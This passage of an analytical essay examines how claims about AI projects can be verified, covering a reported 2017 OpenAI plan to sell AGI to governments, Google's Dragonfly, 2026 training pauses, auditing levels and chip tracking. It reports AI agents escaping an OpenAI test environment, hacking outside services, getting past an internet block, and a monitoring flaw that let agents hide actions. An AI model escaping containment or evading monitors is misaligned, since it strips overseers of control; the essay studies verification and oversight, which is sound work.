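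That would also explain how OpenAI's reply could be accurate and still mislead. "Cooperation between nations" is a fair description of what Hedley presented, but it leaves out what Brockman is said to have made of it. OpenAI objected to the magazine's account of the discussions and of how seriously anyone had taken them. In the words PC Gamer quotes, the company does not deny that Brockman suggested selling AGI to governments, though that would have been the most useful thing to deny if it were untrue. The omission is weak evidence that he did suggest it, since a spokesperson who had not been there in 2017 might also have avoided a flat denial out of caution.

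The reported arguments for the plan differ too. In Hagey's account, Brockman worried about the balance of power. According to The Atlantic, he and Sutskever thought that foreign leaders such as Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin might one day force OpenAI to hand over its technology, so it might as well profit first. If they did argue this way, they had given the idea more thought than a passing remark would need. Hedley's slides, and anything Brockman or Sutskever wrote in reply, would show which version came first and whether the word "auction" came from them or from their critics.

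### How far it got

Whether OpenAI took the plan "seriously" depends on what its executives did about it. The New Yorker reported two such actions, the company meeting and the conversation with a potential donor.

The plan had become a proposal if someone in charge explained it to the staff as a way to fund the laboratory. It is less clear who could have approved it. Elon Musk was OpenAI's main funder until he left in early 2018, and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, took over the leadership only then, according to To Vima. No account, as reported, describes Musk, Altman or the board agreeing to the plan.

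The donor matters more, because the executives might have had the same conversation whether they wanted a friend's opinion of an odd idea or had started to raise money. The magazine did not identify the donor. A conversation with a wealthy individual who listened politely would add little to the case against OpenAI, but one with a person linked to a foreign government would suggest that preparation had begun. The donor probably has a calendar and emails that OpenAI doesn't control, and these could show what the executives asked for.

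Hagey wrote that the idea was "briefly batted around the organization", and OpenAI later used almost the same words. The similarity could mean that OpenAI's version is right, or that Hagey heard it from people who shared OpenAI's view. She had spoken to current and former employees of both companies.

We can be much more confident that there was no sale. AGI did not exist in 2017, so a government could have bought only a right to it, which would have required a contract and a payment. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and its lawyers would surely have asked whether anyone else had a claim on the technology. The former employees who attacked the plan also had good reason to mention a sale if they knew of one.

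### Why it ended

The New Yorker attributes the plan's end to employees talking about quitting, while The Atlantic attributes it to Microsoft's investment. The New Yorker says the plan ended in the same month as the talk of quitting, though Futurism's retelling, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, changed this to "months later". If The New Yorker's date is right, the plan ended more than a year and a half before Microsoft invested, so the investment cannot have been the reason.

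Both explanations could be partly true. OpenAI's leaders may have stopped discussing the plan in 2017 to keep their staff, without ruling it out, and then had no need to return to it once Microsoft was funding the company. In that case, they suspended the plan in 2017 and abandoned it in 2019. Messages from 2018 would help to decide between the explanations. If executives were still listing governments as possible buyers that year, the staff had not ended the plan. If the subject disappears from their messages after an announcement in late 2017, Microsoft probably had nothing to do with the plan's end.

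Why the leaders dropped the plan affects how likely it was to return. If they no longer needed the money, they might have revived it when they ran short again. They could have revived it only after they stopped fearing the loss of their researchers if that fear was why they gave it up. Hedley believed that Altman cared more about losing staff than about the danger of a war between great powers. But Hedley was inferring Altman's motives, and a bad reason for stopping the plan would not be evidence that it continued.

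In 2025 the company launched OpenAI for Countries, which has a similar name. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that it offers governments local control over their data and help in building a national AI industry, and that it supports the American aim of staying ahead of China. It is not a revival of the 2017 plan, which would have offered AGI to Beijing and Moscow.

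### The witnesses and their interests

Most of the named witnesses were on the same side in 2017. Amodei had hired Hedley, whose proposal Brockman is said to have turned into a sales plan. Clark left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic with Amodei and now runs its research institute on the effects of AI, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026).

Amodei has a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and by the end of that week his holding was worth more than $21 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had filed to go public within about a week of each other that June. Hagey wrote that people inside Anthropic already described its brand as the "healthy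 alternative" to its rivals, and a story in which OpenAI's president wanted to sell AGI to Putin suits that brand well.

Amodei also had a personal quarrel with Brockman. He kept Brockman off OpenAI's language-model project, and when Altman asked him to stay in 2020, Amodei said he could not work with Brockman. Over nine years, his resentment could have led him to describe a half-formed suggestion as more of a plan each time he told the story.

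OpenAI, where Brockman is still president, has at least as much reason to play the story down. When it issued its denial, it was preparing to sell shares and had just agreed to do classified work for the Defense Department. It would hardly have wanted to admit that it had considered selling its most important technology to America's main rivals.

Earlier versions of the story are useful because the witnesses had less to gain from them. Aschenbrenner told his version two years before the companies filed to go public. According to Znews' *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, Kevin Roose writes in *The AGI Chronicles*, published in October 2026, that Amodei met colleagues privately in 2020 to tell them what had disturbed him at OpenAI, including its intention to sell future AGI to governments. Anthropic did not yet exist, although Amodei was gathering the group that would leave to found it.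 Roose's evidence for those conversations may come from interviews given much later.

The story also has less support than the number of accounts suggests. Aschenbrenner's informants may later have spoken to Hagey or The New Yorker. Roose's book and The Atlantic's article both include the complaint that OpenAI's leaders misrepresented their talks with Microsoft, so the two probably share sources. Several reports that all come from Amodei's circle are only slightly better evidence than one.

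Better witnesses should be available. The laboratory had about 60 people, so dozens would have attended a company meeting, and most of them did not go on to found Anthropic. One, a junior researcher whom The New Yorker did not name, remembered thinking that the plan was "completely fucking insane". An attendee who has since left the industry and has no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic could say whether a speaker presented the plan as a decision, a proposal or a thought experiment.

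### Records that reporters have seen

The New Yorker's account deserves more weight than the others because Farrow and Marantz cite records from the time as well as interviews. They cite both kinds of source for Brockman's proposal and the executives' growing enthusiasm. They give no source for the conversation with the donor, or for the claim that the plan ended after employees talked about quitting. Those two details matter most for judging how far the plan got and why it ended, and readers can't tell whether they come from a document or from somebody's memory.

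A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the records. If we start with even odds that OpenAI's executives pursued the plan as a real way to raise money rather than a passing idea, OpenAI's denial hardly changes them, because it would probably have come either way. Reporters with access to internal records might describe them as showing a real plan 90% of the time if there was one and 30% of the time if there was not, since notes of a lively meeting can read like a plan. The magazine's description then raises the probability to about 75%. That seems a fair estimate. The published evidence makes it more likely than not that the executives pursued the plan as a proposal, but it is much weaker evidence that they began preparing it.

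Amodei's objection could be the most useful record. According to udn, he warned that the plan could worsen an arms race, contribute to human rights abuses and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. This sounds more like a memo than a remark in a meeting, and Amodei was known for long memos. A memo from 2017 would show that at least one senior researcher took the proposal seriously enough to argue against it in writing, while a comment to a reporter in 2026 would add little to what he had already told others.

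Some of OpenAI's internal writing from those years has reached journalists. Roose's *The Essay That Started the AI Race* quotes from a 2017 essay by Amodei that OpenAI never published. Freedom Bunker describes a Wall Street Journal report based on messages that Amodei sent while he worked at OpenAI. But Roose said in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* that he wrote his book partly because so much in AI was happening in "disappearing signal messages and Slack threads". If executives discussed buyers in disappearing messages, even a thorough search of the company's files might find only the memos of people who objected.

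Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the same period and many of the same people. Witnesses testify under oath and each side can demand the other's documents, so the exhibits and transcripts are a good place to look for Hedley's presentation and any list of possible government buyers. An email from autumn 2017 in which Brockman discussed terms with a donor would be strong evidence that the plan had entered preparation. Not finding one would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the lawyers were gathering evidence about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business and may never have asked about foreign sales.

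### The reported Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

The New Yorker also reported, as Futurism relates, that from 2017 onwards Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched a secret "AGI Manhattan Project". He said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When officials asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

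In this case the accuser, Altman, offered no evidence. He was asking for a great deal of money on the strength of his claim, so it was up to him to give the officials something they could check. A private citizen might hear a true rumour about China before the intelligence agencies did, but Altman could at least have said who told him.

A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have needed thousands of people and enormous numbers of computer chips, and American agencies would have had a good chance of noticing. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that such a project existed before the official looked for it. If the official went through the agencies' files and had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real project, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 4 per cent. If the official only asked a few colleagues and had a 20 per cent chance of detecting one, finding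 nothing would lower it to about 8 per cent. Either way the project probably did not exist, but the official's search may have contributed little to that conclusion.

It is unclear whether Altman was honest. Futurism writes that the official concluded he had "made it all up", which goes further than the official's quoted words. In July 2017 the Chinese government had publicly announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and somebody could have turned that into a rumour of a secret project before it reached Altman. His answer, "I've heard things", could fit either believing such a rumour or inventing one.

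Altman could settle part of this by naming his source so that reporters could question them. If the government released the official's notes, they would show which files the official searched, when, and whether Altman ever offered more than a rumour. They might also show whether he mentioned the countries plan. American officials would have wanted to know about the plan if his colleagues were considering China as a customer while he was warning those officials about China.

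## How an AI company could show that it stopped or never started a project

People at OpenAI could discuss the countries plan without writing software or booking computers, so the plan left little evidence except messages and memories. A company that builds something leaves many more traces, such as code changes, salaries charged to a budget, and logs of the jobs its computers run. In 2019 Google employees used such records to test the company's claim that it had dropped a secret project. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said they had paused some of their AI training, but outsiders could see almost none of the records that would confirm it.

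### Google's censored search engine

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew in protest against censorship. By February 2017, a Google team was working on another, code-named Dragonfly, which would block information about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. Executives threatened to fire employees who spoke out about Dragonfly, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). The project became public in August 2018.

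Google had planned to launch Dragonfly between January and April 2019. In December 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a House committee that the company had no plans to launch it. According to MeriTalk, The Intercept reported a week later that an internal dispute had effectively shut the project down, and a Google spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny this. Dragonfly had reached the preparation stage, and Pichai's statement could have meant either that Google had cancelled the project or that it had suspended it.

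A group of Google employees who had not worked on Dragonfly checked whether work on it had stopped by monitoring the code for two phone apps that Google had planned to release in China. According to The Intercept (2019), they counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February. About 100 people were also still listed under Dragonfly's "cost center", the budget line for the project. The group took these as signs that work was continuing.

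The code was weaker evidence than it looked. One source said that the monthly number of changes had varied between about 150 and 500 since August 2017, which puts December at the top of the range. If the later figure covers both months together, the monthly average had fallen to a little over 200, which would fit either a team that was winding down or a slow period of normal work. Other Google sources pointed out that managers had told staff to finish what they were doing and then move to other teams, instead of stopping at once.

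The budget line was doubtful evidence too. In mid-December Caesar Sengupta, an executive who helped lead Dragonfly, told its staff in a confidential message that "currently we have no plans to launch". He added that managers were changing the cost centres "to better reflect what people are actually working on", so the cost centres had not accurately shown people's work. But if managers had finished that correction, 100 people should not still have been on Dragonfly's line in the new year. Sengupta's message is the closest thing to a cancellation order that has become public, but it contains no instruction to stop work.

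Google called the employees' conclusion "wholly inaccurate". It said that "there's no work happening on Dragonfly" and that the team had moved to new projects, according to Futurism's *Censorship Lives*. On 16 July 2019 Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, whether the company had abandoned the project. Bhatia replied, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to the transcript accompanying *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Hawley's office.

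Before Bhatia's answer to the Senate committee, nobody at Google had publicly used the word "terminated", according to a BuzzFeed News report that Boing Boing (2019) quoted. A Google spokesperson told Harding (2019) that this was nothing new, because the company had already announced in March that work had ceased (*Google Has 'Terminated' Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*). Google's press office continued to use that milder wording. Bhatia's answer was still the best evidence Google had offered, because misleading a Senate committee is riskier than misleading a reporter. But he did not rule out other products for China, and Colin McMillen, an engineer who had resigned in February, expected the company to try again in a year or two under a different code name.

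The employees' method would have worked better if they had waited. Suppose there was a 30% chance that Google was secretly continuing the project. In the first two months, the code might change 95% of the time if work continued, and 60% of the time if Google was really winding the project down. Seeing changes would then raise the chance that work was continuing only to about 40%. By July, a real wind-down might still produce changes 5% of the time. Seeing changes then would raise the chance from 30% to about 89%, and seeing none would lower it to about 2%. But if McMillen was right, half of any continued work might have used new code under another name, and seeing no changes would lower the chance only to about 18%.

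An AI company can carry out a training run without anyone outside noticing, whereas Google could not have hidden the launch of a search engine, which is useless until the public can reach it.

### What OpenAI said it had paused

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of an OpenAI test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that they hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was also on hold.

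Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also continued some work on Astra, a model it thought might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, though many Astra jobs were waiting for more secure computers. The claim therefore covered only one kind of training, on certain models, for two weeks whose dates the announcement does not give. A log of the company's computing jobs could confirm the claim only after somebody had decided which models were "intended for deployment".

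Several news organisations reported the August pause, but they were relying on OpenAI, so their reports add no evidence beyond the company's own statement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) mentions that OpenAI briefed reporters on the day of the announcement.

METR and Redwood Research, non-profits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, which may have overlapped with the pause. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of their visit. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on devices that never left the building. They were there to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, not to check whether training had stopped. OpenAI received a 61-page report,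 while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal what it had removed. Even if they had noticed a training run that should not have been running, the public might not have heard about it.

The September pause was broader but harder to define. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would not resume training that model. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model, and tools let a model do things such as run code or search the web.

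The words "with tool-use" might apply only to inference or to all three activities. If they apply to all three, OpenAI could have continued training without tools and still told the truth. Journalists differed in how they read the sentence. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported a halt to training of the latest models. *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (Exame, 2026) described a halt to training with tools and noted that OpenAI had not said which other models the halt covered or how long it would last.

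On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the three weeks between, anyone relying on the September announcement would have believed that the pause was still in force. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days before 1 October was 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the one run that had gone wrong. If the wider pause began when OpenAI announced it on 25 September, it lasted about six days.

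No outside body has published a check of whether the training stopped in either month. Outsiders can sometimes notice an agent that reaches the internet. For example, Transluce, another organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. But OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which makes them safer but also removes the traces that outsiders were best placed to see.

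OpenAI also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave this as an example of holding models back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". Anyone can confirm that the model is not on sale, but OpenAI's own staff could still be using it. The same document describes internal deployment, in which employees use models for practical work, as a separate stage before public release. "More time" also describes a postponement, so OpenAI could release the model later without having misled anyone.

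### Anthropic, and the doubts about motives

Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. The most detailed outside evidence since then is about the company's overall speed. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding neither supports nor contradicts the August claim, because a company can switch off some environments for a few weeks and still speed up over a year.

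The finding was awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called on the industry to slow down while METR was doing its work. He had not claimed that Anthropic had already slowed, so the finding did not contradict him. But someone relying only on Anthropic's public statements and products could easily have got the wrong impression. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the company's public models could still argue that progress had hardly changed pace, but the unreleased models ruled that out.

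METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication. METR said the removed evidence included some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the cuts make the work harder for others to check, but defended them by saying the details could help competitors go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as they had to trust the IAEA when it said the gap in South Africa's uranium accounts had become small enough.

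*Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (Tangermann, 2026) collects arguments from critics who doubt the companies' reasons for slowing down. Steven Vaughan-Nichols, a technology journalist, suggested that a slowdown would save OpenAI money on research and keep smaller rivals from catching up. The author Cory Doctorow thought the industry and the press might be exaggerating how dangerous the agents' attacks had been.

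If a company wants to save money, as Vaughan-Nichols suspects, it has one more reason to stop training, so a pause is more believable. The pause is also less likely to last, because the company may start again when it has the money, whatever its safety tests have found. Doctorow's suspicion gives more reason to doubt the claims themselves, because a company that gains from appearing to own dangerously powerful technology may also gain from describing a modest interruption as a halt.

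Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, accepted that OpenAI had paused in September but asked whether it would find the root cause or patch the hole and restart as fast as it could. OpenAI later said that its own agents had found several more ways out during the pause, and that it had repaired these before restarting. This partly answers her question, but it again relies on the company's word. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to the separate flaws they found in the summer.

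A court may eventually see more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Those are allegations, but as a plaintiff the state can demand internal documents that OpenAI would never publish. If it asks what the company was training in August and September, it may get the first independent answer.

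### The records that could test such a claim

None of the records that bear on a stopped project is reliable by itself, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead | How to make it hard to alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs, which list the jobs a computing cluster ran | When a training run began and ended, and how many chips it used | Staff can give a job an innocent name. Machines outside the scheduler leave no entry | Give an outsider a digital fingerprint of each day's log |
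| Saved model versions | How far training had got by a certain date | Staff can delete versions or train a copy elsewhere | Fingerprint each version when the system saves it |
| Code history | Whether engineers went on developing the project | Changes may be maintenance or tidying up. A revived project may use a copy with a new name | Keep a second copy on a server that the engineers cannot rewrite |
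| Budgets | Whether the project still had money | Accounts lag behind the work, and a general research budget can hide the cost | Compare them with suppliers' invoices |
| Staff assignments | Who left the project, when, and for what | People can change teams on paper and carry on | Compare them with payroll records and interview people the auditor chooses |
| Cancellation orders | Who stopped what, and on what date | The work may never have depended on an order, as with the Huston Plan | Lodge a copy with an outside lawyer or auditor on the day |

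The digital fingerprint in the table is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. Every evening, a company can calculate a code from that day's log and the previous day's code, and send it to an outsider. If somebody later deletes a job from the log for 3 March, the recalculated code for that day won't match the one the outsider holds, and neither will any later code. The outsider learns nothing about the jobs from the codes.

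This method can prove that nobody has changed the log since the outsider received the code, but not that the log was accurate or complete to begin with. The company must also start sending codes before the dispute. OpenAI cannot now use this method to prove that its logs for August are unaltered, unless it sent codes for them to an outsider at the time.

Saved versions of a model can help check whether training paused, because training programs count their steps. In an invented example, a company says it paused a run on 20 September at step 40,000 and resumed it on 1 October. The run normally completes 1,000 steps a day, so a version saved on 2 October should be at about step 41,000. If it is at step 52,000, the training never stopped. To hide this, the staff would have to relabel the saved version and alter the scheduler log, the electricity records and the dates on other files to match.

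That test works only if a run existed. A company that says it never started one has no stop order or last saved version to show, so it can only give a full account of what its computers did instead. This is like the material accounting used for uranium, but it tracks computing time. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If declared jobs used 6.8 million and repairs and idle time account for 0.3 million, then 100,000 are unaccounted for. A secret run that needed a million chip-hours could not fit into that gap, but one that needed 50,000 could.

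A company could still declare a large secret run under a false name. To catch this, an auditor would have to pick some of the biggest jobs at random and examine the models they produced. Electricity records would help check whether chips reported as idle were in fact idle, since a busy chip draws much more power. These checks require a complete list of the company's computers, including any it rents. They could not detect a plan that never got beyond discussion, which may be true of the countries plan, because such a plan uses no computing time.

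An AI company has a difficulty that Google did not have in 2019, which is that its own software does some of the work and its managers may not know what that software has done. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An executive could honestly sign a statement that certain work had stopped while an agent carried on with it, so logs that agents cannot write to or switch off are stronger evidence than the executive's signature.

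### Outsiders inside the companies

In September, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR is to publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

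OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could work covertly against their developers and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The company says that evaluators may see saved model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This is more access than most outsiders have ever had, but the list does not mention scheduler logs, budgets or staff assignments.

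The rules about talking to people are stricter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Von Arx said only two of the four organisations really seem able to talk to staff. If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

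These limits matter more for finding a hidden project than for testing a known safeguard. If 30 of a company's 3,000 employees know about a project, an evaluator who interviews 20 employees chosen at random has about an 18 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If the company chooses the 20, the chance may be zero. A search of the company's messages would cover all 3,000 employees, but it would miss anything people said aloud or in messages set to delete automatically.

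Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different and weaker promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In that voluntary agreement, AI companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which they can do without anyone checking whether a project has stopped.

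### How much an audit could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how far readers can rely on an audit of an AI company. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust, and the audit expands from a single AI system to the whole organisation. Depending on the audit's level and purpose, auditors might interview staff and examine the inner workings of models, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of management decisions.

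At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the best current practice as of January 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can assess mainly the properties of one system. They could report that a particular safeguard worked when they tested it, but they could not establish that the company had no other model in training, because the company decides what they look at.

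AAL-2 requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor at this level could probably confirm a declared pause if the company provided the right logs, but might still miss a project that senior managers were determined to hide.

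Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out "materially significant deception" by a company, and so support a claim that it had withheld nothing important. That is stronger than the reasonable assurance that financial auditors offer, since a well-organised fraud by management can defeat an ordinary audit. Auditors take fewer of the company's assurances for granted at AAL-3 than at AAL-2, but Brundage and colleagues do not claim that AAL-3 excludes deception. They say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they call for research and trials. So even an honest AI company that is willing to pay cannot yet obtain an audit that would prove it has no secret project.

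METR's access to Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1 and partway to AAL-2. OpenAI's programme allows deep access to particular systems but gives less of the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires. Neither company has said which level it is aiming for.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. Such findings would be particularly useful for a pause. If an auditor had certified OpenAI's September pause on these terms, the certificate would have lapsed on 1 October, and readers would have learned of the change then instead of on 23 October.

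So far, the law focuses more on what companies say than on whether anyone checks it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A company that falsely claimed to have paused training for safety might break this law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes an outright lie somewhat less likely, but the fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the Act does not require an outside audit. The Act would also do little about a statement such as OpenAI's in September, which could be accurate on one reading and misleading on another.

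A company could give outsiders much better evidence of its next pause without waiting for AAL-4. Before the pause, it could give its evaluators a list of the runs it was stopping, the exact time they would stop, and the fingerprints of the last saved versions. The evaluators could compare these with the scheduler logs during the pause and again after the restart, then publish a short statement on whether the runs had stopped, which the company would have no right to edit. METR is already due to study OpenAI's largest run from the inside, so checking whether that run had stopped would add little to its work.

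## How a government could show that it has no secret AI project

An AI company can open its logs to account for the computers it admits to owning, but a government has to account for what everyone on its territory is doing, including agencies with secret budgets, and for computers that appear in no logs. A government can also refuse inspectors visas and imprison people who talk to them.

The claim "we have no secret AI project" must be more specific before anyone can test it. It could mean that the country has no undeclared AI data centre, that nobody there is training a model above an agreed size, or that nobody there is doing a banned kind of research. Outsiders have a fair chance of finding a large data centre, but they are very unlikely to learn what ten researchers are doing in an office.

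### What a secret project would need

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Only a few companies can make these chips or the machines that produce them, so a buyer normally leaves orders, invoices and shipping papers with firms in other countries. Once delivered, the chips are much harder to trace, because from a distance they look like any other computer equipment.

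The chips also need electricity and cooling. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night than during the day. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Internet traffic reveals little, since the chips exchange data inside the building and the operators can disconnect the site.

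The people involved are another source of evidence about a secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who would know about a secret project, such as the people who build, guard and supply its data centre. Paying them all also creates financial records, and specialists who join may suddenly leave a known employer or stop publishing.

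Hiding one of these traces can create another. A government could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under the sea, but Baker and colleagues point out that it might then have to hire one of the few companies that have done this, and that company's staff could reveal the project.

### Two proposals for finding undeclared sites

The main proposals assume an international agreement under which countries declare their AI chips and data centres. Inspectors would then need to find anything a country had left off its list, much as auditors check that a company's accounts are complete.

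Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts. They propose six "layers" of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail. The three technical layers deal with hidden data centres by controlling or tracking the hardware. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working properly unless a verifier regularly renews their permission, or seal ordinary chips inside servers with the same kind of lock. Inspectors could also follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. The other three layers are whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

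The permission locks would make a hidden data centre useless, so nobody would have to find it. But the locks would have to withstand tampering by a government that has the chips in its own laboratories, and researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Millions of chips without such locks are already in use. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner because they need no new technology.

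Satellite images and inspections of suspect buildings are only supplements in this scheme, since a determined government could evade them. According to the paper, a cheating government would choose whichever part of the system it was most likely to defeat, so strong checks on declared data centres would not make up for weak checks on hidden ones.

The six layers may be less independent than they seem. A government that isolates its project's staff and watches their families weakens whistleblowing, interviews, and recruitment by foreign spies at once.

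Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips rather than looking for data centres, mainly because several sites can work together to train one model. A government could spread 100,000 H100s over 20 sites of 5,000 instead of putting them in one place. A state determined to cheat could afford this even if it made training 30 per cent more expensive. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and they think a state could probably hide that.

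They also note that more than 80 per cent of the electricity used by data centres is not used for AI. Inspecting every medium-sized data centre would therefore waste effort and take inspectors into buildings that house governments' classified networks. Advanced chips, however, come from fewer than 20 factories.

Their simplest method could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Countries would register their chips, and inspectors would visit the declared sites, check that a random sample was present and leave cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips. Later, chips could report their locations by measuring how long signals took to reach servers around the world. That would take at least two years to develop, and a government that extracted a chip's secret key could make another device impersonate the chip.

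To find chips that the government never registered, inspectors need the manufacturers' records of how many chips they made and who bought them.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a count of advanced AI chips to estimate how many could be hidden. According to the figures they use from the research organisation Epoch AI, manufacturers have produced about 20.2 million of these chips, and Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million or so, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, but nobody has finished that work yet.

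If the forecast is right, a hidden cluster could have at most about a million chips, because all the others are accounted for. It could also be much smaller or not exist, since the missing chips might be broken, in storage or in the offices of thousands of small firms. The count therefore rules out a secret project that needs two million chips, but not one that needs 100,000. To rule out the smaller project by counting alone, investigators would have to account for all but 100,000 of the 20.2 million chips, or 99.5 per cent. To rule out a cluster of 10,000, they would have to account for 99.95 per cent.

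The total number of chips made has to be just as accurate. If manufacturers had made 5 per cent more chips than Epoch estimates, there would be another million to find. The inspectors in South Africa had a similar difficulty with depleted uranium.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is or what it is being used for. Epoch has matched only about 15 per cent of the total, roughly three million chips, to specific buildings, though it looked only for large, visible sites. A government could run a secret project on a well-known company's computers, and the chips would still count as traced. Ruling that out requires the kind of access to a company's logs that auditors have only begun to get.

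A physical search could narrow the range. A million H100s would draw about 1,000 megawatts. That much power use would be extremely hard to hide in one place, so a hidden stock of that size would almost certainly be spread over many sites. The table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers could see at sites of different sizes.

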